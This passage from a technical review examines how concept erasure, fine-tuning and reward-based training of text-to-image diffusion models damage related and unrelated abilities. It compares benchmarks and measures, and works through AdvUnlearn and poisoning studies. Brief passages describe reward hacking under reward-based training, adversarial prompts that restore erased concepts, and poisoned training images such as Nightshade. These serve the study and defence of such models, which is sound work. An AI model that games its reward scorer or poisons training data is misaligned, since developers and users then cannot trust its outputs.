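| CA | 96.0% | 92.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| SalUn | 90.4% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

UCE preserved concepts best in the other three benchmarks but is among the worst here. SalUn is among the best here, although it was one of the three most damaging methods in the study by Komaei Koma and colleagues. CA scores high but erases weakly, since the classifier still recognised the erased object about half the time.

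Part of the conflict may arise from the models' unusual starting point, since they had just been fine-tuned on a narrow collection of pictures and every test prompt describes something from that collection. Whatever the cause, a method's reputation for preserving related concepts is poor evidence that a particular tuned model has preserved them.

### Does damage fade with distance?

Erasing a concept usually damages related concepts more than unrelated ones. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased ten targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including "corgi" and "Eiffel Tower", by training the model to treat each one as a substitute concept. They then compared the remaining concepts' scores with those under the base model. Depending on the kind of substitute, closely related concepts lost 1.4% to 4.5% on average, and randomly chosen unrelated concepts lost 0.2% to 0.4%. The related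 concepts lost roughly six to ten times as much. These percentages look small partly because of the scale, on which even the erased concepts lost only 4% to 25%.

Replacing the target concept with a distant one, such as a corgi with a banana, removed the target most thoroughly and also did the most damage to related concepts.

Saha and colleagues also found that erasure did more damage to concepts closer to the target. For concepts that should have survived, the share of correct images, as measured by CLIP, fell from 92% before erasure to between 53% and 67% afterwards. They report similar results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

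In an exception on the leaderboard above, erasing an object with ESD, UCE, FMN or CA damaged painting styles more than other objects, even though other objects seem more closely related to the erased one. A test of only closely related concepts would have missed the larger loss. Restricting an edit to one part of the image doesn't solve the problem either. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such methods determine where to erase without specifying which related concepts should survive.

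### Narrower names: "car" and "red car"

In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, erasing "car" removes too little, since the model can still draw a red car. Erasing "red car" removes too much and damages the model's ability to draw a red bus.

Models often still generated an erased concept when prompted with a narrower term. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts such as "car" and "large truck" still produced vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the base model. In seven of the 11 broad categories, this rate stayed above 80% with every erasure method (the paper's text gives eight, but its table shows seven). The rate for kitchen items fell further, from 95% to between 59% and 66%.

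When a tuned model still generates cars, the erasure has failed if the developer meant to remove all vehicles. But if the developer only meant to change what the word "vehicle" produces, the model should still be able to generate them. The tester needs to establish which aim applies before scoring, or the same picture could be listed as a success in one table and a failure in another.

Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, address the problem by editing the encoded prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their method uses WordNet to identify, for example, that a poodle is a mammal. On SEE, it lowered the survival score to 10.0, from 29.5 with an earlier method of the same type. It also needed a special rule to avoid treating "baseball bat" as a mammal. A tester who builds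 lists from WordNet could make the same mistake.

### Attributes that leak onto other objects

Saha and colleagues also used prompts that name two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". With "bench" erased, the model sometimes drew a wooden bird. In the base model, the second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of images, as measured with CLIP. After erasure, the rate rose to 52–61%, depending on the method.

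The increase is large, but some of the leakage may follow directly from successful erasure, because once the bench is gone, the bird is the only object left for "wooden" to describe. To find out whether the model has become worse at matching attributes to objects in general, a tester can use pairs in which both objects should remain. After erasing "bench", for example, the model should handle "a wooden chair and a bird" as well as it did before.

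### Unrelated concepts and open-world forgetting

Neighbour tests need a list of concepts, and no list can cover everything a model can generate. Laria and colleagues call damage across this unlimited range *open-world forgetting*. In the comparison described earlier, they found that training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about five images of one concept changed its output for many unrelated prompts.

The changes can be divided into two types, and a single image can show both. *Semantic drift* means the model confuses one concept with another, such as treating a vacuum cleaner as a microwave. *Appearance drift* affects colour, texture or composition while the subject stays recognisable.

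#### Using a diffusion model as a classifier

To measure semantic drift, Laria and colleagues used each model as a classifier of real photographs, choosing the class name that gives the smallest average error in predicting added noise. For a photograph *x* and class names *c₁* to *c_N*, the probability of class *i* is

$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_i)\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_j)\rVert^2\right)}$$

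Here *x_t* is the photograph with noise *ε* added at time step *t*, and *ε_θ* is the model's prediction of the noise. Suppose the base model's average error on a photograph is 0.140 with the prompt "vacuum cleaner" and 0.143 with "microwave", so the classifier labels it "vacuum cleaner", the prompt with the lower error. If fine-tuning changes the errors to 0.144 and 0.142, the label becomes "microwave". The classifier needs no extra training, and it tests the same noise prediction that the model uses to generate images.

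DreamBooth lowered average accuracy on all seven collections of photographs, with the largest drop on CIFAR10, from 81.60% to 75.92%. The final column shows results for DreamBooth models trained with drift correction, which adds a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions.

| Collection | Photographs per class | Average loss (points) | Worst-class loss | Worst-class loss with drift correction |
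|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 5.7 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| STL10 | 50 | 1.7 | 18.6 | 4.4 |
| Pets | 14 | 4.3 | 36.4 | 17.1 |
| ObjectNet | 5 | 3.2 | 56.0 | 42.0 |
| Food | 5 | 5.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Flowers | 5 | 3.4 | 64.0 | 42.0 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 4.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |

These DreamBooth models used LoRA. Full fine-tuning reduced CIFAR10 accuracy further, to 69.9%, so LoRA roughly halved the loss. Without retain images, accuracy fell to 63.2%. Using 50 raised it to 76.1%, and using 2,000 raised it only slightly more, to 77.1%.

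#### Why the worst class exaggerates the damage

The largest worst-class losses all come from collections with five photographs per class, where classifying one photograph differently changes the class's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Laria and colleagues limited each collection to about 500 photographs to save computing time, which left very few for each kind of flower or aircraft.

Suppose fine-tuning makes a random 10% of answers newly wrong and another 10% newly right, so that average accuracy stays the same. With 102 classes of five photographs each, as in the flower collection, there is about an even chance that at least one class will appear to lose 60 points or more. A tester who reported that class's drop as damage would be reporting random variation.

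The drift-corrected models provide a rough check on this explanation. Their average accuracy was within about 2 points of the base model's on every collection, but their worst flower class lost 42 points. On CIFAR10, which has ten times as many photographs per class, their worst class lost 14 points. Much of the 64-point drop for flowers is therefore probably noise. The 32-point drop on CIFAR10 is better evidence that DreamBooth can seriously damage a single class.

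A tester can avoid the problem by finding the worst classes with one set of photographs and measuring those classes again with another. If a class loses 60 points on the first set and 10 on the second, its true loss is probably close to 10.

#### Recognising and drawing are different skills

Generation takes dozens of denoising steps and uses guidance, whereas the classifier compares errors on noisy versions of a finished photograph. A slight change in those errors can reverse the classifier's answer without visibly affecting a generated image. Conversely, a model may still tell cats from dogs but draw both with too many legs. The base model identified only 23.4% of the aircraft correctly, and few users would notice if it drew the wrong type of airliner.

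The classifier can still check hundreds of classes and flag those that need a closer look. If vacuum cleaners score badly, the tester can prompt both models for "a photo of a vacuum cleaner", using 50 seeds, and have a person or an independent classifier judge the images.

#### The colour drift index

Appearance drift needs other measures. Laria and colleagues used KID, described earlier, along with a new measure of colour. The Color Drift Index (CDI) places every pixel on a standard colour chart that records hue and saturation but ignores brightness. This gives one distribution of colours, *p*, for each set of images. The index is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far the points of one would have to move to reproduce the other:

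$$\mathrm{CDI}(I_a, I_b) = W\big(p(I_a),\, p(I_b)\big)$$

For each of 19 prompts, Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the base model and 1,000 with each tuned model. The seed control averaged 0.11, compared with 0.56 for DreamBooth and 0.52 for Custom Diffusion, so chance variation explains only a small part of the change. With DreamBooth, images of pedestrians shifted far more (1.01) than images of cars (0.35). The background colour of the training photographs also influenced the colours of unrelated subjects.

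The seed control isn't always a lower limit. The drift-corrected DreamBooth models had an average FID of 29.1 from the base model, below the control's 31.3, probably because they shared seeds with the base model while the control used different ones. If so, the comparison understates drift, and a stricter design would generate the tuned model's images with the control's seeds.

#### When a change is not damage

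A changed image can be just as good as the original. Laria and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and it produced shifts about as large as those from DreamBooth or concept erasure. Developers often accept quantization because the images remain good enough, so a shift of that size doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability.

Some changes are harmful even when each image looks fine. After training on one dog, the models generated dogs with less variety in breed and viewpoint. A company using several tuned models for one series of advertisements might also mind if each model produced different colours.

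### Drawing a sample from near to far

The benchmarks suggest a method that a developer can adapt to any target. The examples below are for a model tuned to stop drawing cats.

| Group | Examples | How to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | kitten, tabby | Synonyms and narrower names |
| Near | tiger, lynx, raccoon | Animals of similar kind or appearance |
| Associated | mouse, ball of wool | Familiar pairs and terms close to "cat" in the text encoder |
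| Middle | horse, parrot | Random draw from the same broad category |
| Far | piano, suitcase, volcano | Random draw from a large list of nouns |

1. Decide which concepts should change. For a model that is learning a new dog, this group contains only the new dog's name, and "dog" itself belongs with the near neighbours.
2. Fill each of the other groups with about 20 concepts. Use both a category tree and the model's own text encoder, because a tree will not connect Pikachu with bananas.
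3. Remove concepts that appear in the retain set and any that the base model usually fails to draw. Use separate seeds for this screening.
4. Generate about 50 images of each concept with both models at the same seeds. Score whether the concept is present and, separately, whether the image is distorted.
5. Compare the average loss in each group, treating the concept as the unit of analysis. Repeat the test on the worst few concepts with new seeds before reporting them.

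This comes to 4,000 images per model for the four groups that fine-tuning should not damage. With fewer images per concept, the group averages may still be useful, but the results for single concepts become unreliable. If the models' results differ on 20% of images, the standard error for one concept is about 6 points with 50 images and 14 points with 10. The same groups can be used to test a model trained on poisoned pairs, because the effects of poisoning can also spread to related concepts.

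CLIP was a sensible way to find related concepts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which use it to encode prompts. For newer models that encode prompts with a large language model, the nearest terms may be different, and none of the four benchmarks shows whether distance in such an encoder predicts damage.

A list of nouns also leaves out abilities such as counting and placing objects, which need the compositional benchmarks. Step 3 removes rare concepts that a model draws only occasionally, so those need a separate test with more seeds. Even if 60 randomly sampled far concepts show no damage, as many as 5% of the concepts on the full list could still be damaged.

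## Worked case: removing a concept by training against adversarial prompts

AdvUnlearn erases a concept from a text-to-image model by training against adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues published the method and their own utility scores in 2024, and two other teams later tested it with stricter benchmarks. The loss of utility appeared moderate in the original scores. In the later tests, the model lost between a tenth and two-thirds of its score, depending on what the prompts required.

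### The two levels of training

Each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 training rounds has two levels:

1. The lower level holds the model's weights fixed and searches for a variant of the erased phrase that makes the current model draw the concept again.
2. The upper level holds that prompt fixed and adjusts the weights so that the prompt stops working.

The next round starts from the adjusted model, so the search has to find a new weakness each time.

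The upper level borrows its loss from ESD, an earlier erasure method. If *ε₀* is the base model's noise prediction and ∅ is the empty prompt, training moves the tuned model's prediction for an erased prompt *c* towards

$$\epsilon_0(x_t \mid \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_0(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

This method reverses guidance by subtracting the difference a prompt makes instead of amplifying it. The loss has no term for any other prompt.

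The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. "Successful attacks" is the share of test prompts that still produced nudity under an attack method not used in training.

| Version | Part trained | Retain loss | Successful attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | No | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | No | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | U-Net | No | 43.5% | 26.48 |
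| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | Yes | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.1% | 19.34 |

The second and third rows come close to a matched control, since both train the U-Net with the same erasure loss. Adding adversarial prompts raised FID by a further 8.3 points. But ESD did far more damage when it trained the text encoder, even without adversarial prompts. The table has no text-encoder version trained with adversarial prompts but without the retain loss, so it can't show how much of the damage to the final model came from the adversarial prompts and how much from training the encoder.

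Other results suggest that adversarial prompts aren't enough to explain the damage. Making the search for them much shorter in each round barely changed FID, which was 19.92. Receler also trains against adversarial prompts, but in tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues it lost only 6.7% on T2I-CompBench++, compared with 36.6% for AdvUnlearn.

### The retain loss

To protect ordinary images, Zhang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

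$$L = L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde c) - \epsilon_0(x_t \mid \tilde c) \rVert^2$$

Here *c\** is the adversarial prompt from the lower level, and *c̃* is a prompt from the retain set. The second term penalizes departures from the base model's predictions. Its weight relative to erasure, *γ*, was 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

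The retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]". For the main nudity model, the object classes came from COCO. A language model removed any prompts that might lead to the erased concept. Each training round uses five prompts drawn at random, so each prompt appears about 20 times.

A larger weight *γ* preserved ordinary images better but erased the concept less thoroughly. As *γ* rose from 0.1 to 0.7, CLIPScore rose from 0.282 to 0.300 and the attack success rate rose from 13.2% to 36.6%. Even at 0.7, CLIPScore was below the base model's 0.311.

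### The original verdict and the later tests

With the chosen settings, the model trained to remove nudity had an FID of 19.34 and a CLIPScore of 0.290. Zhang and colleagues concluded that gaining robustness had not substantially reduced the model's ordinary ability. But of the six erasure methods in their table, only SalUn had a lower CLIPScore.

The damage to general ability depended on which concept was removed. After removing Van Gogh's style, FID was 16.96 and CLIPScore 0.308, both close to the base model's. The encoder trained to remove nudity also damaged a second model. When Zhang and colleagues put it into DreamShaper, which uses the same kind of encoder, DreamShaper's FID rose from 23.01 to 27.40 and its CLIPScore fell from 0.312 to 0.295. A developer who reuses a safety-tuned encoder therefore needs to check the utility of the combined model.

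The later tests, by Yousaf and colleagues and by Komaei Koma and colleagues, also used models with nudity removed:

| Test | Team | Base model | AdvUnlearn | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore on COCO captions | Zhang | 0.311 | 0.290 | 7% |
| CLIPScore on COCO captions | Yousaf | 0.265 | 0.239 | 10% |
| GenEval, five tasks | Komaei Koma | 0.459 | 0.412 | 10% |
| GenEval, four tasks | Yousaf | 0.608 | 0.542 | 11% |
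| TIFA | Yousaf | 76.3 | 63.1 | 17% |
| T2I-CompBench++, mean | Komaei Koma | 0.321 | 0.203 | 37% |
| DPG-Bench, 100 long prompts | Yousaf | 56.1 | 34.0 | 39% |
| Unsafe prompts rewritten to be harmless | Komaei Koma | 0.273 | 0.097 | 65% |

GenEval's average score fell less than the scores on T2I-CompBench++, but the losses were uneven across prompt types. Single-object scores barely changed in either study, while two-object scores fell by over 40% in both, from 0.351 to 0.199 in one and from 0.349 to 0.205 in the other. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that scores fell by about half on T2I-CompBench++'s colour, texture and counting prompts, which usually name two kinds of object. They also noticed that the model often ignored the first object in a prompt that named several.

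The model seems to have kept most of its ability to draw a single object but lost much of its ability to draw two at once. This may be partly because every prompt in the retain set names only one object. Training another copy with retained prompts that name two objects, such as "a photo of a dog and a bench", would test this explanation.

AdvUnlearn lost 13.2 points on TIFA over almost 26,000 questions, so a developer with a 3-point margin would have to reject it. The erasure was very effective, though. Across five sets of unsafe and adversarial prompts, Yousaf and colleagues got unsafe images from AdvUnlearn 0.4% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the base model. Some developers might accept the TIFA loss in exchange for that reduction, but they couldn't have learned the size of the loss from the scores published in 2024.

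### Why three papers report different FID increases

All three teams measured FID with about 10,000 images generated from COCO captions. They all found that AdvUnlearn worsened FID, but by different amounts. The table shows how much each method changed FID from the base model's score in the same paper.

| | Zhang | Yousaf | Komaei Koma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's FID | 16.70 | 17.23 | 17.87 |
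| AdvUnlearn | +2.64 | +3.44 | +0.61 |
| ESD | +1.48 | Not reported | +0.09 |
| SalUn | +16.92 | Not reported | +5.10 |
| MACE | Not reported | +7.64 | +0.95 |
| UCE | +0.40 | Not reported | +0.37 |

The gap between 0.6 and 2.6 is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated runs of other generators varied by only 0.2 or 0.3. The gap between 2.6 and 3.4 is less surprising, because the two teams may have used different captions.

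The disagreement more likely comes from how the teams measured FID than from Komaei Koma and colleagues having tested a less damaged version of AdvUnlearn. Both teams also ran T2I-CompBench++. Averaging Yousaf and colleagues' eight category scores gives 0.331 for the base model and 0.205 for AdvUnlearn, and the corresponding figures from Komaei Koma and colleagues are 0.321 and 0.203. Because these losses are so similar, the two AdvUnlearn models were probably about equally damaged.

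The increase is also much smaller in the Komaei Koma study for ESD, SalUn and MACE, so the study's procedure may shrink differences between models in general. The choice of reference photographs, the guidance strength and the image resizing method could all contribute, and only a rerun with matched settings could separate their effects.

AdvUnlearn's FID increase of 0.6 did not show how much the model was damaged. In the same study, a version of another method, ResAlign, had almost the same FID but lost only 2.8% on T2I-CompBench++.

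### The overlap between the retain set and the test

AdvUnlearn's retain set and its original utility test both draw on COCO, so they share subjects. The overlap is partial because the retain set uses simple prompts such as "a photo of a dog", while a test caption might describe a dog chasing a frisbee on a beach.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps show how much this matters. They trained other versions with the same number of retain prompts, but built those prompts from ImageNet's classes instead, and tested all the versions on COCO captions.

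| Source of retain prompts | Filtered by language model | Successful attacks | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.4% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.1% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.0% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.1% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

If the overlap had greatly inflated the scores, the COCO versions should have done better than the ImageNet versions on COCO captions. Instead, their CLIPScores were lower, and all the FIDs were within half a point of each other. The overlap therefore probably doesn't explain why the model appeared undamaged in 2024. However, this isn't a clean test, because ImageNet also contains many everyday objects, and the ImageNet versions erased less, which by itself tends to preserve ordinary ability.

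The overlap may explain more of the GenEval result. The benchmark's single-object prompts, such as "a photo of a bench", have the same wording as the retain prompts, and its detector recognises COCO's 80 object classes. Training directly rewarded the model for keeping its output for such prompts unchanged, so an intact single-object score is weak evidence about objects outside the retain set. Zhang and colleagues show good pictures of objects they say were outside the set, including a toilet and a cassette player, but a few examples are too few to show that such objects were generally unaffected.

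#### What the filter left unprotected

The language model's filter improved erasure, cutting successful attacks from 38.0% to 21.1% with COCO prompts. It did this by removing the prompts closest to nudity, such as those that mention body parts, which are also the prompts where collateral damage is most likely.

In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after AdvUnlearn removed nudity, the model often failed to draw a person when given the prompt "A person". They argue that CLIP stores concepts in overlapping regions when they often appear together, so removing one weakens the other. They found similar losses for stars after removing Van Gogh, and for fresh water after removing tench, a fish. The 65% loss on rewritten unsafe prompts is consistent with these results, because most of those prompts still describe people.

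Kim and colleagues measure such losses by generating images from prompts that contain a word such as "person" and having CLIP choose the best label from "person" and 80 unrelated object names. The share of images CLIP labelled correctly had a correlation of 0.905 with human counts across the methods and targets they compared.

Their own erasure method protects such concepts with a retain set of words that CLIP associates with images of the target, excluding words too close to the target itself. This is a sensible way to choose retain prompts, but the tester then needs words outside that set, such as "crowd" or "swimmer".

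### Contraction and reordering of prompt embeddings

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the damage partly to prompt vectors (embeddings) that end up too close together. AdvUnlearn and several similar methods change only the text encoder, so the team compared the encoder's vectors for harmless prompts before and after tuning. The vectors had moved closer together and had different neighbours.

They measure the first change with the embedding spread. For *B* prompts with vectors *zᵢ*, each scaled to length 1, and mean vector *z̄*,

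$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2$$

The *spread ratio* is the tuned model's spread divided by the base model's. Suppose the only two prompts are "a dog" and "a teapot", and the base encoder places their vectors at right angles, giving a spread of 0.5. If tuning narrows the angle to 60 degrees, the spread falls to 0.25 and the ratio is 0.5. The denoising network then receives more similar vectors for the two prompts, which makes them easier to confuse.

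The second measure, *neighbour overlap*, compares the lists of nearest prompts under the two encoders. It is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the base encoder's three nearest neighbours for "three golden retrievers" are "three dogs", "two golden retrievers" and "three puppies", and after tuning "a cat" replaces "two golden retrievers". Two prompts are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

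| Model | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76.3 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

An overlap of 0.50 means that about a third of each prompt's neighbours changed, as in the example.

#### How strong the evidence is

Within DES, the categories of TIFA questions that contracted most also had the largest drops in score. Across categories, the size of the drop had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Food had the largest drop and a spread ratio of 0.68.

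Both correlations come from a single tuned model and about a dozen categories. AdvUnlearn lost more on counting (19 points) and activities (18) than on food (15), a different pattern from DES, so DES may not be a good guide to AdvUnlearn's losses. The comparisons between models cover only a few text-encoder methods. Neighbour overlap is also nearly the same for DES and AdvUnlearn, although their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points.

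Contraction also can't be the only cause of such losses. MACE edits the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged, yet its TIFA score fell to 62.6, slightly below AdvUnlearn's. The two embedding measures would not have detected the damage from a method like this.

A better test of the explanation is to prevent the contraction and see whether the ability returns. Yousaf and colleagues did this with SAGE, which adds two terms to DES's training. One is a penalty that applies only when the spread falls below the base model's:

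$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{tuned}})$$

The other penalises changes in the relative similarity of prompt pairs that are close together under the base encoder. It equals one minus the correlation between the two encoders' similarity scores for those pairs.

| Training | TIFA | CLIPScore | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread term | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
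| DES with the neighbour term | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| SAGE (both terms) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

Each term recovered most of the lost TIFA score, which is much stronger evidence than the correlations. The neighbour term alone did slightly better than both together, so keeping related prompts in the right order may matter more than keeping all prompts far apart. None of these tests used AdvUnlearn, so the same repair would probably work there, but this is unproven.

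Preserving the old structure can also bring back the removed concept. In a smaller test, the plain version of the neighbour term raised the attack success rate from 1.1% to 4.3%. SAGE avoids most of this increase by shifting the tuned vectors towards "nudity" before comparing their similarities.

SAGE still caused some damage. On long DPG-Bench prompts it scored 53.0, against the base model's 56.1. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7, a larger loss than on the older model. When a developer trains on the spread ratio, a value near 1, such as SAGE's 0.96, mostly confirms that the training worked.

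### Replaying ordinary images or matching the base model

The retain loss in AdvUnlearn belongs to a wider family of protections, which differ in what they ask the tuned model to reproduce. DreamBooth's *prior preservation* replays ordinary pictures of the subject's class during training. For a replayed picture with added noise *ε′* and caption *c′*, the extra term is

$$\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, c') \rVert^2$$

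Laria and colleagues changed one symbol in this term to get *drift correction*. The tuned model has to predict what the base model would predict, instead of the noise itself:

$$\lVert \epsilon_0(x'_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, c') \rVert^2$$

No model predicts the noise perfectly, so even an unchanged model has some error under prior preservation, and training keeps adjusting it to fit the replayed pictures. Drift correction measures error against the original model's predictions on those pictures, so an unchanged model has none and any departure adds to the loss.

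Adding drift correction to prior preservation raised DreamBooth's CIFAR10 accuracy from 75.9% to 81.0%, close to the base model's. Drift correction without the replay term gave 80.6%, so the replayed noise targets contributed very little. The colour drift index fell from 0.56 to 0.30. People shown both versions judged the drift-corrected image closer to the base model's in 66% of comparisons. The newly learned subjects looked about as faithful as before.

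Both terms use pictures from the same class as the new subject, so "a dog" is an easy test for a model that has learned a new dog. Protection is less even elsewhere. For trees in urban scenes, drift correction cut KID from 1.50 to 0.47 but only moved the colour index from 0.66 to 0.64. A tester using KID alone would have concluded that drift correction had solved most of the problem.

#### Matching only at the noisiest step

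Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, apply output matching more sparingly. Their method, DUO, trains on pairs of images that are alike except that one has the unsafe content, and teaches the model to prefer the safe one. The preference loss already includes a limit on how far the model can move from the base model. In early experiments this limit was not enough to preserve ordinary ability, so Park and colleagues added

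$$\lVert \epsilon_0(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T) \rVert^2$$

where *x_T* is pure noise. They left out the later steps so that the term would not protect the unsafe details they wanted to remove. Without the term, strong erasure could make images from COCO captions unrecognisable.

After DUO removed nudity, the model's FID was 13.59, almost equal to the base model's 13.52, and its CLIPScore was 30.84, compared with 30.95 for the base model. (The paper gives a CLIPScore of 19.88 for a gentler setting, which looks like a misprint.) Removing violence was harder, and one of the two settings raised FID to 18.28.

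The first denoising steps largely decide an image's layout and overall colours, which strongly affect FID. Preserving the model's behaviour in those steps could keep FID low even if faces, hands or small objects change in the later steps, which the term does not cover. Park and colleagues warn that the model may get worse at generating concepts that look very similar to the erased one. A later comparison, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), found that DUO and STEREO resist attacks well but significantly degrade concepts that should remain.

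*AEGIS* (2026) trains against adversarial targets without a retain set. Removing tench from Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way lowered the model's CLIPScore from 0.311 to 0.303. Because there is no retain set, the prompts used to test the model at least can't overlap with retained prompts.

### KL penalties in reward-based training

In reward-based training, a model generates images, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated images more likely. The model may learn to please the scorer at the expense of everything else, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The usual protection is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and training maximises

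$$\text{reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned model} \,\Vert\, \text{base model})$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-matching models predict a velocity *v*, the direction in which to move the noisy image, and for these models the penalty at each step reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = k_t\, \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

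where *k_t* depends only on the time step and sampling settings. This is output matching again. The difference is that it applies to the images the model generates while it practises, so it needs no separate retain set. It also gives no direct protection on prompts outside the practice set.

When GenEval supplied the reward, the model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. Four measures of image quality and human preference stayed about the same on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. Liu and colleagues removed test prompts from the training set, including versions with the objects in a different order. But GenEval's scoring rules determined both the reward and the final score, so the GenEval gain calls for the usual caution about scorers used in training.

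In one run, Liu and colleagues trained the model to raise PickScore, a learned preference score, without the KL penalty. Image quality did not fall, but the images for a given prompt became very similar. A tester who looked only at the quality scores would have passed that model. With a suitable penalty, training took longer to reach the same reward but kept the variety.

Researchers have since applied reward-based methods to concept erasure. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) erases concepts from flow-matching models such as FLUX by switching between two rewards, one for removing the target concept and one for preserving ordinary images. It computes the preservation reward on a retain set, and this reward can't protect against damage that its scorer doesn't detect.

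Output matching is also used on newer models. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) uses nearly the same retain loss as AdvUnlearn on FLUX, but matches the velocity instead of the noise prediction. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) trains a FLUX model to imitate several teachers, including a retention teacher that starts as the original model and is trained on COCO. So a good score on COCO captions would be as hard to interpret as it was for AdvUnlearn.

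## Worked case: training on adversarial or poisoned images

Some people fine-tune a model to give it a specific fault, and they usually want everything else to look normal. Beerens and Higham tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that an image classifier would mislabel the model's pictures of one class. Nightshade, a tool from 2023, produces poisoned training images that make a model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word. Tests of both show when the damage stays near the targeted class or word and when it spreads further.

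### Pictures that mislead a classifier

Beerens and Higham fine-tuned ten models, each targeting a different ImageNet class, and limited how far the weights could move from the base model's. Each model generated 100 images of each of the ten classes, using the same seeds as the base model, and Inception-v3 classified them. In the table, FID is the distance between a fine-tuned model's images and the base model's images of the same class. The last column shows the average for the nine models that targeted other classes.

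| Class | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, class targeted | FID, class targeted | FID, another class targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench (a fish) | 0.90 | 0.03 | 89.6 | 38.0 |
| English springer (a spaniel) | 0.98 | 0.28 | 104.4 | 45.5 |
| Gas pump | 0.62 | 0.40 | 75.5 | 55.3 |
| Cassette player | 0.42 | 0.26 | 76.3 | 52.1 |
| Golf ball | 0.97 | 0.81 | 105.3 | 49.6 |
| Garbage truck | 0.87 | 0.75 | 68.3 | 48.5 |
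| Church | 0.94 | 0.83 | 49.9 | 30.5 |
| Chain saw | 0.94 | 0.87 | 124.9 | 87.6 |
| Parachute | 0.69 | 0.63 | 54.2 | 35.7 |
| French horn | 1.00 | 0.98 | 70.2 | 48.9 |

The tuning worked very well on tench and English springer and much less well on the other classes. For chain saw, parachute and French horn, even the drop on the target class could be due to chance. Only a few of the ten models are therefore useful for testing whether a strong fault can stay confined to the target class.

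On classes a model was not trained to target, accuracy changed by 4 points or less in 82 of the 90 comparisons and fell by 0.4 points on average. This was an easy test because no two classes in the set are closely related. A harder test would check whether targeting English springer also affects a similar class, such as cocker spaniel. The prompts were also very simple ("Photo of a tench"), so the experiment doesn't show whether the tuned models could still count objects, place them correctly or handle ordinary user prompts.

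#### Did image quality survive?

Beerens and Higham conclude that the model kept its general ability after fine-tuning. They base this on FID, the small distance between images generated from the same seed before and after fine-tuning, and their own visual inspection, for which they describe no blind comparison.

FID is weak evidence for the conclusion. Each class had its highest FID in the model that targeted it. The paper argues that FID did not significantly increase for the other classes, but it gives no baseline, which a seed control would have provided. The last column of the table is a rough substitute, and it shows only that the target class changed more than the others. Sets of 100 images are also far too small for a reliable FID. Comparing scores between classes is misleading, since chain saws had a higher FID than the target class in six of the ten models.

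FID may also partly measure the attack itself. Training changed the pictures until Inception-v3 mislabelled them, and FID normally uses features from the same network. Pictures that mislead the network probably have unusual features, so FID could rise even if a person saw no difference. This is an inference, because Beerens and Higham don't name the network they used to compute FID. If it is right, accuracy and FID are not independent evidence, and a distance based on CLIP features would be a better check on quality.

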